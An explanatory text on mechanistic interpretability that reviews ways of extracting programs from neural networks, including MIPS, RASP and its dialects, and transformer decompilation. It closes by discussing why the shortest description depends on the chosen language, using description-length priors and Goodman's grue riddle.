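With several variables the problem is worse, because the network may store mixtures of the quantities that would make its rule simple, as Tan and colleagues' network did with the Lorenz system. MIPS has a partial remedy. If f is linear, one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate, and the outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to look for simple weights. It brings the update matrix into Jordan normal form, in which each stored number depends on as few others as possible, then removes more terms and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Michaud and colleagues print the program for the sum of the last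 five inputs with and without these normalizers:

| New value of | Without normalizers | With normalizers |
|---|---|---|
| a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| c | b − e + 8 | b |
| d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

The two programs differ only in their coordinates, and substituting the rules into one another confirms that they compute the same sum. In the right-hand version, it's obvious that the program stores the last five inputs and adds them up. Michaud and colleagues report that normalizers sometimes determined whether MIPS succeeded at all.

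The normalizers also favour some programs over others. Suppose an update matrix has rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0). If δ is exactly 0, the update moves one number into the other's place and then discards it, like a memory of the previous input. For any positive δ, the Jordan form has two separate numbers, which the update multiplies by √δ and −√δ. Because trained weights are never exactly 0, MIPS uses the coordinates for δ = 0 whenever δ is below 0.7. This high threshold favours programs that pass values along a chain of variables.

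### The benchmark

Michaud and colleagues wrote the 62 benchmark tasks by hand. Each maps one or two lists of integers to another list. They discarded any task that their RNNs could not learn perfectly, and they favoured tasks involving minimum, maximum, majority and absolute value, which they expected RNNs with ReLUs to learn more easily. MIPS solved 32 of the 62. They also list which part of MIPS is responsible for each task, which gives these totals:

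| Rule needed | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Other integer formula | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of MIPS's successes are linear rules, such as adding up recent inputs or copying an earlier one. MIPS mostly failed on nonlinear integer rules, which use the ten operators.

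OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The comparison dates from January 2024 and does not describe current language models. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo was given one pair of ten-item lists and three attempts, while the RNNs trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. The differences still show some effect of vocabulary. GPT-4 Turbo solved the running maximum and minimum, which Python supplies as built-in functions, and MIPS solved neither.

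### Why the other tasks failed

Michaud and colleagues explain only some of the 30 failures. They attribute the failures on the majority tasks (finding the most frequent number so far) to continuous variables in the hidden state, which MIPS cannot express. They attribute the failure on |x| − |y| to noise and nonlinearity, which put a few wrong integers into the lookup table. That formula has only five symbols, so it was short enough for the search to find, but the search accepts only exact matches and the errors ruled it out, although a person could still see the rule in the table.

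The causes of most other failures have to be inferred. MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, which is surprising because remainder is among its operators and it solved addition in base 2. The new digit in base 3 is (carry + c + d) % 3, where % means remainder. This formula has four quantities and three operators, so it takes seven symbols, one more than the limit. The networks for bases 3, 4 and 5 had zero error, so noise probably didn't cause those failures. The limit didn't prevent addition in base 2 because the values there are bits, and MIPS can count any number of bits.

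The length limit does not explain why MIPS failed on the running sums modulo 4 to 8. It solved the sum modulo 3 with (b + a) % 3, which has five symbols, and the others need only a different constant. Michaud and colleagues do not list the constants that the search could use, so one may have been missing. The networks differ more than the formulas do, with one hidden number in the smallest network for modulo 3 and 2, 3, 4, 4 and 67 in those for modulo 4 to 8. If a network spreads the sum over several numbers, each needs its own update rule, and possibly none of these rules is short. The same could be true of detecting even numbers, where D(x % 2) has four symbols but the network used five hidden numbers.

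MIPS's failure on the running maximum looks more like a gap in its vocabulary. The network had one hidden number and almost no error. The usual formula, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, needs division, which MIPS lacks. If H is a step function, a + (b − a)·H(b − a) takes ten symbols. If H is the ReLU, a + H(b − a) takes six, few enough that the search should have found it.

In at least one case where MIPS failed, neither vocabulary nor size seems to be the problem. The task was to output the number of bits seen so far, modulo 2, which needs only a variable that flips at each step. The network had zero error and was as small as the search allowed, and Michaud and colleagues do not say why MIPS failed.

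### Adding floating-point numbers

Michaud and colleagues propose extending MIPS to floating-point numbers, other discrete mathematical structures and transformers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) addresses floating-point numbers and transformers with a new kind of transformer that stores each quantity as a separate number. Attention can copy only one number from one position, and each small MLP reads just two numbers. Training gradually makes every choice of input all-or-nothing. Afterwards, PySR fits a formula to each MLP, and the researchers check whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a window.

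On five new tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, the extracted programs had typical errors between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.009. On 24 integer tasks, they were fully accurate on 20, while Zhang and colleagues count 21 successes for MIPS. Their list of MIPS successes includes the maximum of the last two numbers, which is not among the 62 published tasks. If that entry is correct, MIPS can express some form of maximum, so something else must explain its failure on the running maximum.

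These results don't show that floating-point numbers would fix the failures of MIPS. The majority tasks are not on the list, and Zhang and colleagues left out every task whose rule PySR's default operators cannot express. The method also failed on binary division by 3, as MIPS had, with an accuracy of 0.67. It needs a network built for extraction, so it cannot work on an ordinary transformer.

The change of vocabulary alters the extracted algorithms. For the parity of the last two bits, MIPS produced an XOR. Zhang and colleagues' program, after simplification, is x + y − 2·x·y, which equals XOR when x and y are bits. For the maximum of the last two numbers, they obtained y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the MLPs and trained again, the network could no longer do this arithmetic and learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it.

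## Program languages built to resemble transformers

Zhang and colleagues changed the transformer until each of its parts fitted a formula or a simple copying rule. Other researchers have instead designed languages, known as the RASP family, to fit the transformer. The primitives of these languages imitate attention heads and MLPs. An MLP applies the same function to each position separately.

An attention head scores each position that the current one may draw on, using a query computed from the current position and a key computed from the position being scored. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The head then returns the weighted average of the values at those positions.

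Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, made a programming language out of these parts and called it RASP. A RASP variable has one value at each position. Three variables come built in: `tokens` (the text itself), `indices` (the position numbers) and `length`. There are three kinds of operation:

- `select` compares a key at each position with a query at each position, and returns a table of the pairs that pass the comparison.
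- `aggregate` averages values according to that table. If a row selects two positions that hold 10 and 20, the result for that row is 15.
- Element-wise operations apply any function to the values at each position.

This program finds which of two letters is more frequent:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
share_a = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
share_b = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
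answer = "a" if share_a > share_b else "b"
```

The comparison `1 == 1` is always true, so every position averages over the whole text. For "bab", `share_a` is 1/3 and `share_b` is 2/3, so the answer is b. Written this way, the program needs 26 shares for an alphabet of 26 letters.

Parity also has a short program in RASP. One `select` and one `aggregate` compute the share of ones, and multiplying that share by the length gives their number, so the answer is `(share_1 * length) % 2`. The program takes three lines for any number of bits, whereas an OR of AND-clauses needs 512 clauses for ten bits. It is short because RASP counts any function of one position's values as a single operation, even if the function is hard for an MLP to compute.

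### Dialects and long inputs

Later dialects restrict RASP to match particular kinds of transformer, and these restrictions determine which tasks have a program. In B-RASP, every value is true or false, and attention reads a single position, such as the latest one that meets a condition. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) proves that B-RASP is equivalent to transformers with this kind of attention. A formal language is a set of strings, and it is star-free if a finite automaton can recognize it without counting in cycles, as the automaton would have to do to tell even counts from odd ones.

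C-RASP, short for counting RASP, has a different central primitive. It returns the number of positions so far that have some property, and a program can add and compare these counts. The two dialects overlap only partly:

| Task | B-RASP | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| Check that brackets are well nested, at most four deep | yes | yes |
| Find the more frequent of two letters | no | yes |
| Report the latest symbol that is not a blank ("flip-flop") | yes | no |
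| Parity | no | no |

These differences matter because of a conjecture about what transformers learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes that if a task has a short program in RASP-L, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. RASP-L is a restricted dialect of RASP in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a version of the conjecture for C-RASP. The proof also covers an extended C-RASP that can use position numbers, which adds tasks such as recognizing strings of a's with even length.

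The evidence for the C-RASP version is fairly good. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers tested on one set of problems generalized to longer inputs on those that an extended version of C-RASP can express, and failed to on the others. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language (one that a finite automaton recognizes). In their experiments, expressibility in C-RASP predicted generalization better than earlier classifications did.

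The proofs guarantee less than the experiments suggest. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that they assume an idealized learner, trained on ever longer inputs until it settles on a single algorithm. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) adds that, for C-RASP in general, no procedure can compute how long the training inputs must be. The theory therefore cannot establish whether training on inputs of up to 50 tokens is enough for a given task. It also does not show that a network that generalizes runs the short program.

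### Compiled transformers and readable transformers

In an early use of RASP, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. Element-wise operations become MLPs, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. This gives researchers networks with known algorithms for testing interpretability tools. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reverse the compiler. It reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its outputs behaved the same as the original program. Compiled weights have a simple, regular form, so this result is weak evidence about networks that learned their weights from examples.

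In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead restricted the transformer before training it, so that its weights convert directly into Python. Each variable has its own place in the network. An attention head either copies a value from one position or adds up values from all the positions that match a rule, and an MLP is a lookup table. As in Zhang and colleagues' network, training gradually makes each choice all-or-nothing.

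The code can still be long, though. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) re-tested the method on nine tasks. The programs for listing a sequence's distinct values from most to least frequent have over 2,000 lines. The best one from the original training setup got 83% of the output tokens right but only 16% of the complete answers. Lee and colleagues could trace particular errors through the code, but they did not recover the algorithm. Even their handwritten solution is awkward. The matching rule in an attention head cannot test whether one position comes before another, so they had to put the ordering into a lookup table whose size grows roughly as the input length raised to the power of the vocabulary size.

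In another case, a program that reports how often each value occurs scored 100% on its test sample but answered six for an input of seven 4s. The code counted correctly, but its vocabulary of possible answers lacked seven because no training example had a count of seven. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values.

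### Translating an ordinary transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from transformers trained in the usual way. The programs are written in a dialect called Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP, which uses softmax averages as real attention does. It starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which encode the token and its position number as one-hot vectors.

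Their first step is an exact translation, which depends on one assumption. Transformers contain layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

Layer normalization is not linear, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the variance of its input. Huang and colleagues assume they can replace this division with multiplication by a constant, giving (x − mean)·γ′ + β, without noticeably changing the network's behaviour. If the replacement is exact, some D-RASP program computes the same function as the network, and they show how to write it.

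In the first layer, the network adds a token part and a position part at each position. A head's score is the product of a query and a key, so it expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` with its own matrix, and the head's output becomes two variables, an average of tokens and an average of positions. The rows and columns of the matrices therefore stand for tokens and positions, so the method, unlike MIPS, doesn't have to guess at coordinates. The width of the hidden layers doesn't affect the size of the program.

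The length of the translated program grows rapidly with the number of layers. If the translation splits each MLP into one function per input variable, each layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by ten, so four layers take it from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. Each head needs a `select` for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million. When the task is to find the most frequent letter, a one-layer network translates to 56 lines and a four-layer network to 16,201,616.

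### Pruning and the library

The second step shortens the program by removing the parts that make no difference. Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to minimize the two-part score, the difference between the pruned and original predictions plus λ times the number of connections kept. They prune coarse groups of connections first, so they never have to write out the 16 million lines.

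They measure fidelity by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network agree at every scored position. After varying λ to trace a Pareto front, they take the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%, and count the decompilation as a failure if no program qualifies. Both networks for the most-frequent-letter task were decompiled into the same three-line program. The first line averages the tokens seen so far, the second uses each letter's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. One `aggregate` is enough for 26 letters because a D-RASP variable can hold a whole list of shares.

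Huang and colleagues then try to replace what remains with primitives from a library. For matrices, the library includes "the key equals the query", "the key is the previous position", "every third position" and "all zeros". They try these in a fixed order, starting with "all zeros", and accept the first that keeps at least 95% of the program's match accuracy after pruning. This order acts as a simplicity prior, though it isn't calculated from the primitives' lengths. For MLPs, they first try leaving the input unchanged, then functions such as "harden", which puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 everywhere else.

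If no primitive fits a matrix, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers and prints it as a heatmap. For an MLP, it prints sample inputs beside their effects on the output. This fallback is often needed, since primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the final projections onto output tokens and 19% of the MLP operations. Replacement also lowered match accuracy for some networks, from 92% to 80% for one that solves three interleaved majority problems and from 94% to 86% for one that counts upwards. Both finished programs fall below the 90% standard, although the average over all programs stayed at 95%.

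The number of lines also doesn't reflect how hard the element-wise functions are to approximate. D-RASP has a four-line program for parity. It averages the tokens, divides the share of 1s by the share of start markers (there is only one, so the result is the number of 1s), outputs whether that number is odd, and predicts. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for brackets nested up to four deep has the same form. It allows another opening bracket when the opening brackets outnumber the closing brackets by less than four times the number of start markers. The MLP can approximate that threshold easily, but parity is harder because it flips with every additional 1.

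Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP if it rounds its values to a fixed precision, omits `pos` and uses only certain weights. Under those rules the parity program no longer works, because 500 ones and 501 ones in a long input round to the same share. Whether parity has a short program thus depends on the precision the language allows.

### Copying and sorting

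Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to the longer inputs, and the researchers decompiled the networks that did. On the other three (parity, addition and copying strings with repeats), no network generalized and decompilation failed. Networks generalized on 14 of the formal languages, and decompilation succeeded on 9 of those and on none of the other three.

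One network copies a list of numbers in which none repeats. Its program has two main steps:

1. At each position, `select` the previous position and store its token in a variable `a1`.
2. `select` the earlier position where `a1` equals the current token, and output the token there.

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6. At 23, `a1` is 14, and at 6 it is 23. Once the network has written 14, the second step finds the position where `a1` is 14 and writes the number there, 23. Then it finds the position where `a1` is 23 and writes 6. No number follows 6 in the input, so a constant preference for the end marker makes the network write that next. Special rules for the separator produce the correct first number. Researchers had already found this mechanism, the induction head, in language models, and earlier work on RASP had proposed it for this task.

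Every operation in the program matched a primitive, and the program's match accuracy was 94%. The library suits the task well, since it includes the two comparisons the task needs, "previous position" and "key equals query". But Huang and colleagues show that even without the replacement, the matrices have the same diagonal patterns with more noise. In this case, the library made the patterns cleaner but did not create them.

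The sorting network has one layer and one head, and neither its attention matrix nor its MLP matched a primitive. The heatmap shows that each number gives the highest scores to slightly larger numbers. For the input 10, 15, 4, 9, the separator attends to the smallest number, 4, and the network writes it. Attention then goes mostly from 4 to 9, from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 15. The MLP picks out the largest entry in the resulting average. No number in the list is larger than 15, so its attention spreads over the whole list, and the MLP turns this diffuse average into the end marker.

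A person can read this algorithm from the heatmaps fairly easily, even though the library has no matrix for "the nearest larger number". The library can shift by a fixed amount, which would find 10 from 9 but not 15 from 10. It also includes "harden", but that function has no output for a diffuse average, which may be why it did not fit. Match accuracy fell from 95% after pruning to 90% in the finished program.

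When the strings to copy can repeat a symbol but not a pair of neighbouring symbols, the program has to match two symbols. Huang and colleagues found two ways of doing this in networks from the same training run. In the earlier network, saved at step 3,300, one `select` favours positions whose previous token equals the current token. A second favours positions where the token two places back equals the token just before the current one. The head adds the two scores, which multiplies their effects on the attention weight because the softmax takes exponentials. If each match adds 5 to the score, a position with both matches gets about 148 times the weight of a position with one.

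The finished network's MLP combines the current token with the two before it into a single variable, with a separate entry for each combination. With 16 symbols, that makes 4,096 entries, not counting the special markers. One `select` then matches pairs within these combinations. Both networks were more than 99% accurate on the longest inputs, so the change in mechanism was not visible in the test scores. The library contained a primitive for combining variables in this way. Without it, the second program would have had a large unexplained function in the middle. The random seed also affects the algorithm. Of ten networks trained on this task with different seeds, Huang and colleagues decompiled seven and obtained four different programs.

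### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues conclude from the decompilation failures that networks which do not generalize probably rely on "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms". They treat this as a finding about transformers, not a weakness of the method. The inference works only if decompilation seldom fails for other reasons. They name two such reasons, layer normalization that is hard to replace linearly and MLPs that are hard to split, and say that these cases appear to be uncommon.

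Their results on formal languages suggest otherwise. On five languages, the network generalized but decompilation failed, each time at the step that replaces layer normalization. These five networks made no errors on the longest test inputs. One of the languages is brackets nested up to three deep. The networks for depths two, four and twelve all gave programs that count brackets, so a short program for depth three exists. Another is strings without three zeros in a row, for which a program needs only the current symbol and the previous one. The networks may use some other method, but failure at this step is not evidence that they do.

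A third language in this group is a form of flip-flop. Huang and colleagues remark that the failure fits the theory, since C-RASP cannot express flip-flop. D-RASP is less restricted because it can use `pos`. For inputs up to any fixed length, a `select` that favours later positions and ignores blanks will find the latest non-blank symbol. Huang and colleagues also say that their test set was not designed to be hard for this task, so the perfect score may overstate what the network learned.

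MLPs that could not be split did less harm. Huang and colleagues decompiled the finished networks for unique pairs and for even-length strings of a's, even though they could not split the MLP in either. The program for even-length strings looks up where the text starts and passes that position and the current one to a single function, which works out whether the distance between them is even. No primitive matched this function, so the main part of the algorithm appears only as a heatmap.

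The failures among networks that did not generalize have several possible causes. Some of these networks had not learned their task even at the training lengths, so they may have contained no correct algorithm to extract. The network for addition was right on 50% of the short inputs, and the one for strings in which the numbers of zeros and ones differ by a multiple of three was right on 68%. Six other networks were nearly perfect up to length 50 and failed on longer inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to length 50, three of the six passed the layer-normalization step and could be pruned, while the other three still failed. The original failures of the three that passed therefore came from their behaviour on inputs unlike any they had trained on.

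The best evidence for the authors' view comes from a separate test in which they left layer normalization unchanged and pruned only the connections between components. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, so the linear replacement was not the only obstacle. But a network can use most of its connections for a computation that has a short description in other variables, just as the short Lorenz equations gained many extra terms when written in mixed coordinates.

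They also trained ten networks with different seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying without repeats | 7 | 7 |
| Counting upwards | 1 | 1 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Copying with unique pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |

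The two columns mostly agree, which supports a link between generalization and short programs. But the last three rows show exceptions in both directions, since at least three networks generalized and were not decompiled, and at least three were decompiled but did not generalize. A successful decompilation is good evidence that the network computes something close to the program, because the program reproduces the network's outputs. A failure is much weaker evidence about the network, because the linear replacement, the pruning or the range of inputs could also have caused it.

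These networks are all small versions of the GPT-2 design, with at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 numbers per position, and each was trained from scratch on one task. The smallest version of GPT-2 itself has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its exact translation would have about 49 trillion variables even without splitting the MLPs. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a single token-by-token matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read as a heatmap. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a short RASP program, but think that it may contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest. They have not yet tried to extract any. The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues do apply to models of that size, but each describes only one head.

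## Why the shortest description depends on the language

As the parity example showed, an algorithm can have a short description in one language and a very long one in another, so a search that favours short descriptions may return it in the first language and reject it in the second. Information theory makes the preference for short descriptions precise. One of its theorems seems to limit how much the choice of language can matter, but it is of little help in mechanism extraction.

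### Two-part codes and prior probability

Suppose one person has a network's inputs and recorded outputs, another has only the inputs, and the first wants to send the outputs in as few bits as possible. She can send an explanation H, followed by corrections for whatever H gets wrong. If D stands for the outputs, the total length is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the explanation and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the H with the smallest total. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an outcome of probability p, so the corrections are short when H makes the data probable.

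The same relation turns any code for explanations into a set of prior probabilities:

P(H) is proportional to 2^(−L(H))

A description of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the probability. Minimizing L(H) + L(D|H) is then the same as maximizing P(H)·P(D|H), which by Bayes' rule picks the most probable hypothesis H given the data D. A simplicity penalty is therefore an assumption about which algorithms are likely, and the language determines which ones.

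*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a code that doesn't require writing down H. The sender and receiver start with identical models. The sender encodes each output using the model's current predictions, and both then train their copies on that output in the same way. The sum no longer contains L(H), but the starting model and the training method now determine which data take few bits to send, and the code doesn't produce a readable description.

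### The invariance theorem

For two universal (Turing-complete) languages A and B, such as Python and Lisp, the invariance theorem states that

|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c

where K_A(s) is the length of the shortest program in A that prints the string s, and c is the same for every s. The proof is short. Write an interpreter for B in A, and put it in front of any program written in B. The result is a program in A that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found the theorem in the 1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds that some universal machines fall outside it, such as one that reads its programs as tally marks. A 20-bit program could take about a million marks on that machine.

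The constant c hardly matters for very long strings, but the descriptions extracted from neural networks are short. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. At four bits per symbol, the longest integer formula that MIPS can return takes 24 bits, and the longest formula that PySR could return for the force laws takes roughly 100 bits, not counting constants. A difference of hundreds of bits is larger than either formula.

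The theorem's usefulness also depends heavily on which languages count as "reasonable". *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language identical to an existing one, except that one very short program stands for a long program of the builder's choice. This method can make any explanation the shortest, and the theorem still holds.

Most extraction languages are not universal, so the theorem does not cover them. An OR of AND-clauses, for example, cannot contain an interpreter for a language with XOR. To compute parity, it needs 5,110 more operators than an XOR formula on ten bits and over ten million more on twenty, so no constant bounds the difference. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, distinguishes this kind of growth from the fixed difference in length that comes from choosing one language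 over another. Researchers can detect the growth by extracting programs for several input sizes, but they cannot detect a fixed difference this way because it is the same at every size.

### Reversing the order of two explanations

A fixed difference of a few bits can change which algorithm has the shortest description. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x and y, that are always 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when they differ. It might be computing the absolute difference or the squared difference, since both fit every recorded output. Now take two languages with eight symbols each, which share x, y, 1, +, −, × and max. The eighth symbol is `abs` in one language and `square` in the other. If all eight symbols are equally likely, each takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

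| Explanation | Language with `abs` | Language with `square` |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | abs(x − y): 4 symbols, 12 bits | max(x − y, y − x): 7 symbols, 21 bits |
| Squared difference | (x − y) × (x − y): 7 symbols, 21 bits | square(x − y): 4 symbols, 12 bits |

The nine-bit gap makes one explanation 512 times as probable as the other before any data come in, and which one is favored depends on a single primitive. The two explanations give different answers on other inputs, such as the pair 3 and 0, where one gives 3 and the other gives 9.

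Including both primitives would produce a tie, but a larger vocabulary increases the number of bits per node. With 16 equally likely symbols instead of 8, each node takes 4 bits instead of 3. A 10-node program then grows from 30 bits to 40 if the new primitives don't shorten it. They would have to cut it to 7 nodes (28 bits) to make its description shorter than before, since 8 nodes would take 32 bits. If they leave that program unchanged but cut a competing 12-node program to 7 nodes, the competing program goes from 36 bits to 28 and becomes the shorter of the two.

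A code can reduce this added length by giving the new symbols less probability. If the eight new symbols share 1/16 of the probability, each takes 7 bits and each old symbol takes about 3.1. The old 10-node program then grows only to 31 bits, and a new primitive shortens a program if it replaces at least three old nodes. But treating the new symbols as unlikely is another assumption about which algorithms the network uses.

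### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1955 with an example about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. But if "grue" means green before 1 January 2030 and blue from then on, those emeralds also fit the claim that all emeralds are grue, which predicts that emeralds will be blue in 2030.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language. The definition of "grue" mentions a date if the basic words are "green" and "blue". But let "bleen" mean blue before 2030 and green afterwards. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the claim that emeralds are always green becomes "emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", which now mentions the date. Each language can define the other's words in a line, so the constant in the invariance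 theorem is tiny here, but it is still as large as the difference in length between the two claims.

Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible because past cases can support predictions about future ones. He proposed that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many predictions that came out right, while nobody has such a record with "grue". On this account, the preference for "green" depends on its history of use, not the length of its definition. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that green things look alike to people because recognizing them was useful to our ancestors.

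An operator library such as PySR's is a list of entrenched predicates. It includes addition and sine because they have served people well in mathematics and physics, but that is little evidence of what helped a particular network in training. Buckner gives the example of features that make image networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Machine-learning researchers describe these features as incomprehensible to humans. A simplicity prior written in human operators gives a mechanism built on such features a very low probability, however much the network relies on it.

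There are still good reasons to use human operators: a person has to read the result, and a network trained on arithmetic or human text may well have learned some of the same concepts. But extraction is partly meant to find out whether it did, and the prior fixes part of the answer in advance.

If two explanations of a network disagree on some input, researchers can run the network on that input, as with 3 and 0 above. They don't have to wait until 2030, as they would with emeralds. Running the network does not help with explanations that agree on every input, such as XOR and x + y − 2·x·y for bits. Choosing between those takes evidence from inside the network, and without it the choice depends on the language.

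### Scoring every formula

Symbolic regression has the most developed practice for setting such priors. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, removed the element of chance from the search by generating every formula of up to ten nodes from x, free constants, reciprocal, +, −, ×, ÷ and powers. This gave 5.2 million trees, which reduced to 134,234 distinct formulas. They fitted the constants of each one and ranked them all by description length:

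L(D) = −ln(likelihood) + k·ln(n) + cost of the constants

Here k is the number of nodes and n is the number of different symbols in the formula. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A constant takes more nats to describe when the data determine it to more digits.

PySR's node count gives θ·x·x and θ·xˣ, where θ is a free constant, the same complexity because both have five nodes. The score k·ln(n), for k nodes and n kinds of symbol, is 5.49 nats for the first and 6.93 for the second, because the first uses three kinds of symbol and the second four. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, points out that this score also depends on the library, since tan(x) scores lower than sin(x)/cos(x) only if the library has a tangent. The two score 1.39 and 6.93 nats, so including the tangent makes the same function 256 times as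 probable.

Because n counts only the symbols in the formula, adding operators to the library does not increase the calculated description length of formulas that don't use them. But the receiver must also know which symbols the formula uses, and Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this information out. For a formula with five kinds of symbol, naming them takes 5.8 bits with a library of 8 symbols and 12.1 bits with a library of 16.

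They applied the method to the expansion of the universe, using 1,590 supernovae. The standard law, the Friedmann equation, has the form θ₀ + θ₁·x³, where x is 1 plus the redshift (how much the expansion has stretched the light). It came 37th, and the winner was θ₀·xˣ:

| Formula | Misfit | Structure | Constants | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀·xˣ | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| θ₀ + θ₁·x³ | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

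The standard law fits the data 4.33 nats better than the xˣ law, but its description is 9.25 nats longer. The two curves nearly coincide at the small redshifts where most of the data lie, so the choice between them depends on the prior. The form xˣ is short because the library allows any expression as an exponent, and without powers the search could not have written it. The library also has no whole numbers, so the search had to write x³ as x·x·x. When Bartlett and colleagues allowed a single symbol for the 3, the standard law moved up to 34th.

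More data can outweigh the prior. For a different type of measurement, of which only 32 exist, simulations showed that the standard law would need about 1,000 at the current precision to rank first, even if it were true. Mechanism extraction has the opposite problem, because researchers can record as many outputs from a network as they like. If a formula is only approximately right, its misfit grows with the number of recordings while the description length of its structure stays the same, so with enough data a longer and slightly more accurate formula always overtakes it. Changing the number of recordings then has much the same effect as changing λ, the weight on length, and the choice is just as arbitrary. Network outputs also have no measurement noise from which to calculate a likelihood. When Bartlett and colleagues tested their search on noiseless data, they had to compare formulas by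 mean squared error instead.

In that test, the exhaustive search did find the standard normal curve, as the seven-node expression 0.3989·0.6065^(x²), which PySR missed in ten hours on 24 processor cores with the same operators. The curve is written as a power of 0.6065 because the library had no exponential. Exhaustive search is limited to short expressions, however. Desmond estimates that a run up to ten nodes takes about 200 processor-hours and that far more computing power would add only about one node.

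The description length of a constant also depends on the language used to write it. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) encode each weight of a network as a fraction, so 0.1 has a short description, 1/10, and the smaller number 0.02234 has a longer one, 1117/50,000. They chose this code to match intuition about which numbers are simple. In binary, 1/10 has no finite expansion.

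### Priors learned from known equations

Physicists would probably not expect xˣ in a law of nature. The k·ln(n) term cannot reflect this because it does not depend on how the symbols are arranged. For example, it gives sin(x) + sin(y) and sin(sin(x + y)) the same length, although sums of sines are common in physics and nested sines are rare.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors for symbolic regression*, replaced the term with a small language model trained on 161 equations, most of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The model estimates how probable each symbol is given the symbol above it in the tree. If that pair never appears in the equations, the model uses the symbol's overall frequency, scaled down. P(H) is the product of these probabilities. In Goodman's terms, the model measures how entrenched each combination is.

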